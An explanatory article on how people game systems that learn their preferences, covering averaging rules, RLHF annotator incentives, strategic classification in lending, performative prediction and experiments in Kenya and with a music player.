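# How People Game Systems That Learn Their Preferences, and What It Costs to Make Honesty Pay

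## What does it mean to game a system that learns your preferences?

A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or their statements and acts on the inference. Examples include a social network feed that orders posts by what a person has watched and liked, a chatbot trained on human ratings, and a scheme that assigns children to schools from lists their parents rank. These systems learn what people want only through their reports, meaning here anything a person does that the learner treats as evidence of preference, such as a click, a rating, a choice between two answers, or a ranked list. Reports change what the system does next, so a person who knows this has a reason to game the system, which means choosing reports for their effect on it.

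### How the learning works

Recommender systems mostly learn from behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, explains how the main feed works. The software gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, cuts them to about 700 with a lightweight model, predicts how the person will react, and ranks about 500 by a single score. The predictions include how likely the person is to enjoy a post, skip it or send it to a friend, and are based on past likes, comments and viewing time.

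X, formerly Twitter, does much the same with a larger pool of posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the published code builds the "For You" timeline. The system starts with about 1,700 posts and predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one in various ways, such as liking it or replying. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the 2023 release, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to one analyst's reading cited in the paper. With those weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37, which beats the 0.30 scored by a post with a 30% chance of a like and none of a reply. Replying angrily to a post therefore counts as strong evidence of wanting more posts like it. The public code omits the current weights, so people who try to steer their feeds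 are partly guessing.

AI models learn from more explicit judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons, typically by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better, and use them to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how highly people would rate any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Many of the people who compare answers are paid annotators. Ordinary users also report their preferences through thumbs-up buttons and occasional requests to pick between two replies.

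The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score *r* and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance. In training, developers start with people's choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. Each choice pulls on the scores in proportion to how improbable it was. When the current scores put A's chance at 73%, a vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. A surprising vote therefore affects the scores more than an expected one, and the training process has no information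 about why someone cast it.

In the last step, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that fitting one score to many people's comparisons amounts to using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's reports into one outcome. When people disagree, such a rule can give them reasons to report strategically.

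### Five people and a thermostat

Averaging is the simplest aggregation rule, and it shows the difficulty without any machine learning. Suppose five people share a room, and their ideal temperatures are 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 degrees. Each person enters a number, and the thermostat sets the room to the average. If everyone reports honestly, that is 21 degrees.

The person who wants 24 finds this too cold. Entering 30 would raise the average to 22.2. Entering 39 would raise it to exactly 24, since the other four reports add up to 81 and (81 + 39) / 5 = 24. Entering 39 is a misreport, meaning a report that is chosen for its effect on the learner and differs from the one the person's preference alone would produce. It is also the person's best response, meaning the behaviour that serves them best given the rule and what the others do. It brings the temperature three degrees closer to their ideal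 and moves it a total of ten degrees further from the other four people's ideals.

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) say that a person can manipulate a rule when the honest outcome differs from that person's own view and some misreport would move the outcome toward it. With the average, this is true of everyone except the person who wants 21. They add that whether people take the opportunity depends on what they know about the others and on whether they care about truthfulness as well as the result. Someone would need to know the other four reports to enter exactly 39, but would only need to suspect that the room will come out too cold to enter 30.

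The others can exaggerate back. If the dial has no limits this never ends, because any one person can always find a number that produces their own ideal, and the five ideals differ. Real dials have ends. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out what happens then. For five people the best response is five times one's own ideal minus the sum of the other four reports, cut off at the ends of the dial. Suppose the dial runs from 10 to 30, everyone can see the current entries, and people revise them one at a time:

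| Who changes their entry | Entries, in order of true ideal | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 18, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 21.0 |
| The person who wants 24 | 18, 20, 21, 22, 30 | 22.2 |
| The person who wants 18 | 10, 20, 21, 22, 30 | 20.6 |
| The person who wants 22 | 10, 20, 21, 29, 30 | 22.0 |
| The person who wants 20 | 10, 10, 21, 29, 30 | 20.0 |
| The person who wants 21 | 10, 10, 26, 29, 30 | 21.0 |
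| The person who wants 22 | 10, 10, 26, 30, 30 | 21.2 |
| The person who wants 21 | 10, 10, 25, 30, 30 | 21.0 |

The changes stop here because nobody can do better by changing only their own entry. Renault and Trannoy proved that averaging the entries always gives exactly one such stable temperature, and that nearly everyone ends up entering the lowest or highest setting.

Exaggerating has done harm even though the room is back at 21 degrees. The result now depends on the dial's range. If the dial ran from 0 to 30, the same five people would end at 20 degrees, and if it ran from 10 to 40, they would end at 22. The entries are also no longer useful as information. Someone who used them to plan next winter's heating would wrongly conclude that two of the five want 10 degrees. And if the person who wants 18 went back to an honest report while the other four entries stayed the same, the room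 would warm to 22.6, even further from what that person wants. Renault and Trannoy still see merit in averaging when everybody exaggerates, because it can give a minority some influence on the result where a majority vote would give it none.

Two standards describe rules that avoid this contest. A rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a best choice for each person, at least when the others are honest too. It is strategyproof if honest reporting is a best choice whatever the others report. The second standard is stronger. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) notes that in elections, if voting truthfully is always at least as good as any alternative, then it is stable for everyone to vote truthfully. The reverse does not hold, because a rule that checks each person's report against the others' may work well among honest people but fail once some of them lie. The average fails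 even the weaker standard, since the person who wants 24 gains by entering 39 when the other four are honest. Setting the room to the middle entry, the median, would remove this temptation, but it has a drawback.

Like the thermostat, RLHF combines many people's reports into one result that everybody uses, in this case a model. But annotators usually cannot push the result by naming a bigger number, because developers commonly keep only which of two answers an annotator favoured, even where the form offers eight grades of preference, as Lambert describes. Annotators can instead choose the answer they like less. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two annotators and MaxMin-RLHF, an existing training method that makes the least satisfied annotator as well off as possible. Answer *a* is worth 0.5 to each annotator. Answer *b* is worth 0.75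 to one and 0.375 to the other. Honest reports lead to *a*. If the annotator who favours *b* reports in a way that makes *a* look worthless to them, the method switches to *b*.

### Misreports that help the learner

A misreport is not always an attack. Suppose a room has one occupant, who wants 24 degrees, and a cautious controller that moves only halfway from its default of 20 towards whatever the occupant enters. An honest entry of 24 would give 22 degrees, so the occupant enters 28 and gets 24. The occupant has exaggerated to get the temperature they want, nobody else is worse off, and the controller does what its designers intended.

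Recommenders can also react too strongly. Some people surveyed for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) said they ignore content they like to avoid getting too much of it later. Skipping a video one would enjoy is a misreport by the definition above, but it may well lead the system to produce a better feed than honest viewing would.

But such corrections are fragile. If an engineer removes the controller's caution without telling the occupant, the next entry of 28 produces 28 degrees. If some people correct for the system's faults and others don't, the same entry means different things from different people, so no single adjustment works for everyone.

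People can deliberately teach a system without misreporting their preferences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the 2023 ranking formula gave negative feedback a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they did not want. Users who do this are trying to influence what the system learns, but they are still reporting their preferences truthfully.

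### Four aims

People misreport with at least four different aims, and evidence about one says little about the others.

People may game a system to get a better result for themselves or to change the result for everyone. The occupant who wants 24 degrees and enters 39 wants a better result for themselves, as does the viewer who skips a video to keep the feed varied. Someone who never sits in the room but thinks that offices waste heat might enter 10 to change the temperature for everyone. Similarly, an annotator might pick answers with a certain political slant, whatever their quality, because millions of people will use the model. These two aims are hard to tell apart with a shared thermostat, which has only one temperature, but easier to distinguish with a personal feed, where a person can adjust their own recommendations without caring what anyone else sees.

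Another aim is to get paid for less effort. If the landlord paid a euro for each entry, somebody might type 21 every morning without thinking about the temperature. An annotator on piece rates might always choose the longer answer without reading either one. This stretches the definition of a misreport a little, because the annotator chooses the report for what it earns and does not care what the model learns. It belongs here because the report again does not come from a preference about the answers. The last aim is damage, as when someone enters an absurd number to make the room unusable, or a competitor floods a shop with bad ratings.

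*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) makes some of the same distinctions for recommenders. It says people may answer a system's questions inaccurately to change their own recommendations, to change other people's, or to help or harm content providers. It also says most users will probably just pick what they like best most of the time.

Keeping the aims apart is useful because a defense against one may not work against another. A strategyproof rule removes the motive to misreport for a person who wants a better temperature. It doesn't deter the annotator who skips the reading, because honest work takes time under any rule, and it offers no assurance against a saboteur, whose goals may not be among the preferences it was designed for. Checking annotators' work may catch the careless one but miss a careful partisan.

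### Honest mistakes and changing minds

Much misleading evidence about people's preferences involves no gaming. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, describes an "inversion problem", which is that one cannot simply read preferences off behaviour, because habit, fatigue, context and strategy also shape it. In its example, a smart pantry records that someone eats crisps whenever they are available and infers that the person prefers them. The person would rather eat something healthier but gives in to what is at hand.

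Annotators make honest errors too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they judge under time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Lambert adds that they tend to favour long answers, flattering ones and certain kinds of formatting. An annotator who falls for a confident tone believes the chosen answer is better. Preferences can also be unstable, so that there is no fixed ideal to report. Someone who has just run up the stairs may sincerely enter 18, then want 22 half an hour later.

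One way to identify gaming is to ask what people would do if their reports affected neither the outcome nor their pay. The person who entered 39 would go back to 24. The annotator who never read the answers would probably stop answering. The annotator fooled by a confident tone would make the same choice again.

All of these look alike in the data, but they do different amounts of harm. In the earlier example, people choose A over B 73% of the time and the fitted gap between the scores is 1. If coin flips replace a tenth of the votes, the gap shrinks to about 0.89. If that tenth always goes to B instead, the gap falls to about 0.65, and once the share that always goes to B reaches a little under a third, the order reverses. The arithmetic is the same whether those voters are partisans of B or honest people biased toward long answers, but the remedy differs, because a rule that rewards honesty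 can change how the partisans vote but can't correct the honest mistake.

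## What happens when people respond to a rule learned from their own data?

A designer who expects misreports can try to remove the reason for them, or can predict them and allow for them when fitting the rule. Researchers have studied the second approach mostly in lending, school admissions and spam filtering. A lender, for example, learns from past borrowers which features go with repayment, and new applicants then change those features to get a loan. Loans are a convenient place to start because every applicant wants the same thing and the lender eventually finds out who repaid.

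### Anticipating the response

The number of books in a family's home predicts well how a child does at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that if a school used this to choose its pupils, parents could fill an attic with books nobody reads. In their model, a learner first publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. People who would be rejected then change their features if the cheapest change that gets them accepted costs less than acceptance is worth. The learner's score is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features. Since the learner knows the costs, it can work out how people would respond to any rule and publish the one that scores highest after they respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best result for a player who has to commit first.

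Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, one with each whole-number score from 0 to 99 before anyone pays to raise theirs. Those with an original score of 50 or more will repay, and the others won't. The loan is worth 205 euros to each applicant, and each extra point costs 10 euros, perhaps in fees for credit cards they don't need. An applicant will therefore buy up to 20 points.

If the lender accepts everyone with at least 50 points, the 20 people with natural scores from 30 to 49 buy enough points to reach 50 and get loans they won't repay. If the lender raises the threshold to 70, someone with a natural score of 50 can reach it for 200 euros, but someone at 49 would have to pay 210 and gives up. The lender again makes no mistakes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) proves that this works for any score that is a weighted sum of features. If extra points don't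 change whether an applicant will repay and everyone faces the same costs, the lender should take the best threshold for honest applicants and raise it by the most points anyone would buy.

But 20 qualified people, those with natural scores from 50 to 69, now have to game the system to get a loan they could have gotten honestly before. The lender will refuse any of them who don't know how or think it's wrong. If only 30% of applicants at each score are willing to game the system, the lender approves 6 people who won't repay with a threshold of 50, and refuses 14 who would with a threshold of 70. In this example, raising the threshold reduces mistakes only if more than half of the applicants game the system.

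The calculation is easy because there is only one score. When people can change many features, the difficulty depends largely on the costs of changing them. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is a value assigned to the new features minus a value assigned to the old ones, or zero if the difference is negative. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning no fast method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other costs nothing in at least one direction. If one child has more books and another has better grades, either the extra books or the better grades would have to cost nothing.

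### Who pays for the higher threshold

The lender in the example can choose any threshold, and the choice determines who bears the cost of gaming:

| Threshold | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people refused | Average cost for a qualified person to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0 | €0 |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | €11 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | €42 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | €65 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the social burden. It counts what each qualified person would have to pay to be accepted, whether or not they decide to pay it. They proved that the conflict in the table is general. If it costs more to look like a better risk and nothing to look like a worse one, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best honest threshold also imposes a higher burden. They criticize earlier work for mostly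 considering the two ends of the range, here 50 and 70, when the right choice will often lie in between. A disaster relief agency, for instance, has to avoid giving much of its aid to people who faked their need, but the people in real need may be the least able to prove it.

They also suggest starting near the honest threshold and raising it gradually, because people take time to learn how a system works. Their example is a group of self-published romance authors who used private chats to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

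The burden also falls unevenly. If each point costs some applicants 20 euros, their average burden at a threshold of 70 is 84 euros, compared with 42 for other people. Those of them with natural scores from 50 to 59 can't profitably reach 70, so the lender refuses them even though they are qualified and willing to game the rule. At a threshold of 50, neither group has any burden. Milli and colleagues proved that the gap between two such groups never shrinks as the threshold rises.

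A lending threshold can burden one group more than another even when raising a score is equally hard for both. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Creditworthy black applicants therefore tend to need a larger increase to reach a high threshold, and the difference grows as the threshold rises. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they are to raise, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

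All of this assumes that the extra points mean nothing. But someone who raises their score by paying off debts may really become more likely to repay. If an applicant with a score of 45 can do that, a threshold of 50 encourages them to improve, while a threshold of 70 gives them no reason to try because the loan is out of reach. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, studies how to classify people who can both game the rule and really improve, in a way that penalizes gaming and rewards improvement. Old data can't show which changes are real, so, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* notes, the learner has to put a rule into use and observe people's outcomes after they respond to it.

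### Retraining instead of anticipating

To anticipate people's responses, a learner has to know their costs. Most organisations instead just refit the rule when it stops working. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 50 and learns after each round who repaid. It finds 21 people with a score of exactly 50, of whom 20 defaulted, so it raises the threshold to 51. Everyone with a natural score from 31 to 50 then buys enough points to reach 51, and most of them default too. The same thing happens each round until the threshold reaches 60. Of the 21 people who now score exactly 60, 10 default and 11 repay. Refusing them all would cause more mistakes than it prevents, so the lender stops raising the threshold. It keeps making 10 bad loans every round, though a threshold of 70 would have prevented them all.

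Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of this situation. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, as when a bank judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Gaming is a special case. Their main tool is a map from models to data. If the learner uses a model with parameters θ, people respond, and the data that result have the distribution *D*(θ). With ℓ for the error the learner wants to keep small, there are two ways for a model to be good:

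$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data people produce in response to it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest error after people have responded to it. For the lender, a threshold of 70 is optimal and every threshold from 60 to 70 is stable. Retraining that starts below 60 stops at 60. That is bad for the lender, but it costs the average qualified applicant 11 euros instead of 42, and Milli and colleagues count the lower burden in favour of such solutions.

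A variation on an example by Perdomo and colleagues shows that an optimal model can make predictions that are wrong on average. In it, a coin's chance of heads depends on a published forecast. If the forecast is 50%, the chance is 60%, and every 10 points added to the forecast adds 3 points to the chance. A forecast of 64.3% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 75% gives the smallest average squared error. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but the error falls from 0.230 to 0.225 because the coin has become more predictable. Similarly, a recommender that aims only at accurate predictions could do well by making people's choices easier to predict.

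### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion. Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the error curve can change when the model or the data change. Strong convexity, γ, is the least upward bend that the error curve has anywhere, so a large γ means that the best model stands out clearly. Retraining is certain to converge if

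$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

If the model changes by an amount *d*, the data shift by at most ε*d*. That shift changes the slope of the error curve at the old best model by at most βε*d*. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of change in the model, the new best model is at most (εβ/γ)*d* away from the old one. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the one before, and the process settles.

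A thermostat with one occupant, who wants 24 degrees, makes a good test case. Each month the thermostat sets the room to the average of last month's entries, which minimizes the squared error. The occupant exaggerates in proportion to their discomfort. If the room is too cold, they enter 24 plus *s* times the number of degrees it is off by, and if it is too warm, they subtract that amount from 24 instead. If ℓ is half the squared error, β and γ both equal 1 and the sensitivity is *s*, so retraining should converge if *s* is below 1.

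| Month | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 23.75 | 3.75 |

The mild exaggerator's room gets closer to 24 degrees every month. The strong exaggerator's room swings further from 24 each time, and on a dial that runs from 10 to 30 it would end up alternating between 15 and 30 degrees forever. Neither person is trying to deceive anyone. The thermostat treats each entry as a plain statement of preference, when it is a reaction to last month's temperature. If the thermostat moved only halfway towards the average entry each month, the strong exaggerator's room would approach 24, going from 20 to 25, then 23.75, then 24.06.

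The condition is tight in the sense that retraining can fail to settle if ε reaches γ/β, or if the error is not smooth or not strongly convex. It can also settle when the condition isn't met, as the lender's threshold did at 60, even though a count of mistakes is neither smooth nor strongly convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo that needs no limit on sensitivity if the learner picks at random from a collection of models. Such a mixture can be close to stable however strongly people react.

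A stable model, one that retraining no longer changes, may still be a poor one. If the error is strongly convex and doesn't depend too sharply on the data, stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst one possible, and retraining reliably converges to it when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

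Retraining can also produce a rule that fits its training data well but predicts badly once people respond to it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a rule based on three behaviours, of which the best predictor was also the easiest to manipulate. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. After retraining, the error was 1.9 on the new training data and about 1,490 in use. The next retraining brought back the original rule, and the process kept alternating between bad rules that had each fitted the latest data well. A rule that allowed for people's responses had a higher error on the original data, 7.3, but its error in use was 6.9. In a similar simulation in an earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), refitting on all past data stopped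 the alternation but took more than a thousand rounds to get close to equilibrium.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tried their method on real people. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to game the apps. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. Regulations kept the researchers from lending money to participants, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid weekly rewards. They tested it with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi.

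In some weeks participants got a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these payments to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. They assumed that the cost of a change grows with the square of its size, so that doing something *a* more times than usual costs ½*ca*² for some number *c*. Under this assumption, a person who earns β cents each time will do it β/*c* more times.

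| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra per week for a reward of one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Average length of calls, in seconds | 3.1 million | practically none |

The individual estimates are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Texts are cheaper than calls, and it is harder to get other people to call you. If everyone responded equally, gaming would hardly affect the predictions, since the learner could subtract 29 texts from every count. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. When texts earn money, a high count may mean that someone normally sends many texts or is good at gaming. The corrected rule therefore relies less on behaviours that are easy to change. In the formula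 for guessing income, the standard rule subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and the corrected rule 0.107, while the reward for each call made fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use made them look like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner or someone intelligent. It assigned them at random to the standard or the corrected rule. Some saw only the target, and others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. The typical error, measured as the gap between what the app paid and what it would have paid with full knowledge of the person, was as follows:

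| | Standard rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary behaviour, without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The corrected rule's error, when its formula was disclosed, was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. The correction added 8 cents of error on ordinary behaviour. Secrecy also worked fairly well in this setting. Participants who didn't know the formula mostly guessed wrong, and only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75.4% for those who saw the formula.

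This is good but limited evidence that anticipating people's responses can make a public rule workable. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income to begin with, so neither rule predicted income well. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was too uncertain to count as a finding, and a clear advantage appears only when all the targets are combined. The model also overestimated the gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule when the actual error was $4.64. People may have been less willing to send pointless texts for a few dollars than the model assumed, and might try harder for a real loan.

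### When the costs are unknown

The researchers needed weeks of randomised payments to measure these costs, and few designers will go to that trouble. Asking people is cheaper but less accurate. In the August 2026 online appendix to their paper, Björkegren and colleagues compare the measured costs with ones inferred from hypothetical questions. The survey gave a cost of 3.8 for texts sent and 5.4 for calls made, although the measured costs of these behaviours differ by a factor of about 14. The model predicts that survey costs would still have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement in guessing income, but none of the improvement in guessing intelligence.

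A learner can also find out how people respond by trial and error. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner knows neither people's true features nor their costs, and it publishes a new classifier every round and learns from the responses. The paper compares the learner's losses with those of the best fixed classifier, taking into account that people would have responded differently to that one. This approach assumes that costs stay fixed, but Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) argue in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that today's decisions affect future costs. For example, if a lender rewards phone calls, someone may start selling fake ones, making calls cheaper to fake for next year's applicants. The researchers' method plans in two stages for a range of possible costs that depends on the learner's decisions.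 They find that accounting for this link reduces the uncertainty and curbs gaming better over time.

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple set of rules that becomes impossible to learn once people respond strategically, meaning no number of examples guarantees a nearly optimal choice. The paper then looks for cases where learning remains possible among rules and costs with a regular geometric structure.

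### When people want the system to get them right

A loan applicant wants to be accepted whatever the truth is, but someone using a music service usually wants it to know what they like. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) extends the theory to people who share the system's interest in accuracy, so they gain from a correct classification instead of a positive one. This formal change is small, but it can reverse the advice to the designer.

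Suppose the service plays jazz to anyone whose listening gives them a jazz score of at least 50. One jazz lover scores only 45 because she plays her jazz on vinyl, so she streams a few albums to reach 50. A man who dislikes jazz scores 55 because of his flatmate's parties, so he skips tracks until he is below 50. Both are deliberately changing their scores, and this makes the service more accurate. If the service raised the threshold to 70, as a lender might to keep out unqualified applicants, jazz lovers with scores from 50 to 69 would have to stream more jazz than they want just so the service would keep playing it. The higher threshold wouldn't screen anyone out, because people who dislike jazz aren't trying to reach it.

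The feedback problem remains even when people want the system to learn correctly. The only occupant wanted the thermostat to learn the right temperature, but it never did when *s* was 1.5.

Interests conflict again when many people share one result. The office worker who enters 39 to get 24 degrees wants a particular outcome whatever the others prefer, and so does the annotator who favours answers with a political slant. But unlike loan applicants, they don't all push in the same direction. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* allows for people who want different outcomes, which makes the designer's job harder. Raising the loan threshold works when everyone exaggerates upwards, but it worsens the mistakes about anyone who exaggerates downwards. These models also leave out groups that coordinate and people who plan beyond the next decision.

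The advice that carries over best to preference learners is to rely less on evidence that is easy to fake. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social network that ranks pages by their likes, which are informative until people have a reason to manufacture them. Likes are easy to fake, as text messages were in the Kenyan experiment, while an hour of viewing is harder to fake, more like a long call. But the correction in Kenya needed survey data on each participant's income and other characteristics, as well as weeks of phone data from people with no reason to change their behaviour. Preference learners usually lack both. A lender can at least wait to see who repays, but a recommender mostly has more clicks to go on, from users who know that those clicks will also shape their feeds.

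## Do users shape their behaviour to train recommender systems?

Researchers have disagreed about how often ordinary users choose their clicks and likes to influence what they see later. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* expected most people just to pick what they like, on the grounds that they put little thought into how a recommender works. It added that those who do try to influence it often only want to boost a favourite creator. But several surveys and an experiment with a purpose-built music player suggest that trying to influence recommendations is common, at least in mild forms. There is much less evidence on how well it works.

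### Naive and forward-looking users

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, which reports the experiment, starts by contrasting two kinds of user. When the system recommends an item *Z*, the user responds with some behaviour *B*, such as playing a song to the end or skipping it, and gets a benefit *U*(*Z*, *B*). A naive user chooses whatever gives the most benefit right now. A forward-looking user chooses a policy π, meaning a rule for responding to any item, that gives the most benefit over all *T* recommendations:

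$$B_t^{\text{naive}} = \arg\max_{B}\ U(Z_t, B) \qquad\qquad \pi^{\text{forward}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

In the second formula, the user's beliefs about the algorithm determine how later items depend on responses to earlier ones.

Suppose a listener gets 3 points of enjoyment from a sentimental ballad and none from skipping it. She believes that if she plays it, the service will fill the rest of the session with ballads, which are worth only 1 point each because she soon tires of them. If she skips it, she expects a mixture of songs worth 2 points each. With ten more songs to come, playing the ballad gives her 3 + 10 = 13 points and skipping it gives her 20, so she skips a song she likes. With only two more songs to come, she would play it. If she believed the service learned only from likes, she would play the ballad but not press "like".

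A naive listener would play the ballad in all three cases. Naive users behave the same way regardless of how the algorithm works or how many recommendations are still to come. A forward-looking user's behaviour can depend on both, and the experiment tested whether people respond to either.

### The music-player experiment

Sarah Cen and four colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants listened to music in five-minute sessions on a player that let them like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The songs came at random from a bank of 196, whatever the participant did. On a real platform, users' behaviour affects which songs they hear next, and those songs affect their later behaviour, so it is hard to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

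At the start, half of the participants heard that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end. The other half heard only that the study was about what people in general like. Everyone used the first session as they would use a service like Spotify. Before the second session, the researchers randomly told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would now give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no new information.

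People who were told about likes gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for those who were told about listening time. The table compares the effect of each message with that of giving no new information, and the effect of promising recommendations with that of making no promise.

| Behaviour in the session | Told that likes count more | Told that listening time counts more | Promised recommendations |
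|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear effect | no clear effect | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | no clear effect | no clear effect | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | no clear effect | no clear effect | shorter |
| Variation in listening time | lower, but not significantly | higher, but not significantly | lower |

Both predictions of the forward-looking model held for likes and dislikes, but the evidence on listening time is weaker. Someone who wants to communicate their tastes through listening time should stay longer on songs they like and leave songs they dislike sooner, which would make their listening times vary more. Listening times did vary more among the people who were told about listening time, but the difference could have been chance.

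The researchers were also surprised to find no clear sign that the messages had a stronger effect on participants who expected recommendations. Those participants had the most reason to use a tip about the algorithm. The researchers suggest that participants assumed from experience that likes matter most, whatever the message said. But this explanation leaves open why people with no recommendations to gain responded to the messages at all. They may have acted out of habit or to help the study.

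Participants in an experiment sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and someone who hears that likes matter could take it as a request for likes. The best evidence against this explanation is that promising recommendations changed all five measures. The promise mentioned no particular behaviour, and each participant saw only one version of the study, so it gave them little idea of what the researchers hoped to find. Participants under 35 also made 5.6 more fast skips when promised recommendations, while older ones made only 1.3 more, which is hard to explain if both groups were obeying the same cue. The researchers add that people who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, although the message didn't mention likes. This is less convincing, because a participant eager to please might concentrate on listening time and neglect the buttons.

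The promise led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, and everyone else to give 1.5 more. This fits the forward-looking model, since frequent users probably care more about good recommendations.

The experiment can't show how many people strategize, because it compares group averages. It also can't show whether strategizing gets people better music, because the songs were random. Real platforms rarely tell users what their algorithms count, and people may behave differently where more is at stake than a few songs. The people who clicked "like" more often may also have just been giving honest feedback more often, rather than misreporting their preferences.

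### What people say they do

The survey that followed the experiment includes clearer cases of misreporting. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands. Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, and "dislike" on ones they enjoy, to stay unpredictable. Others browse privately or keep several accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations.

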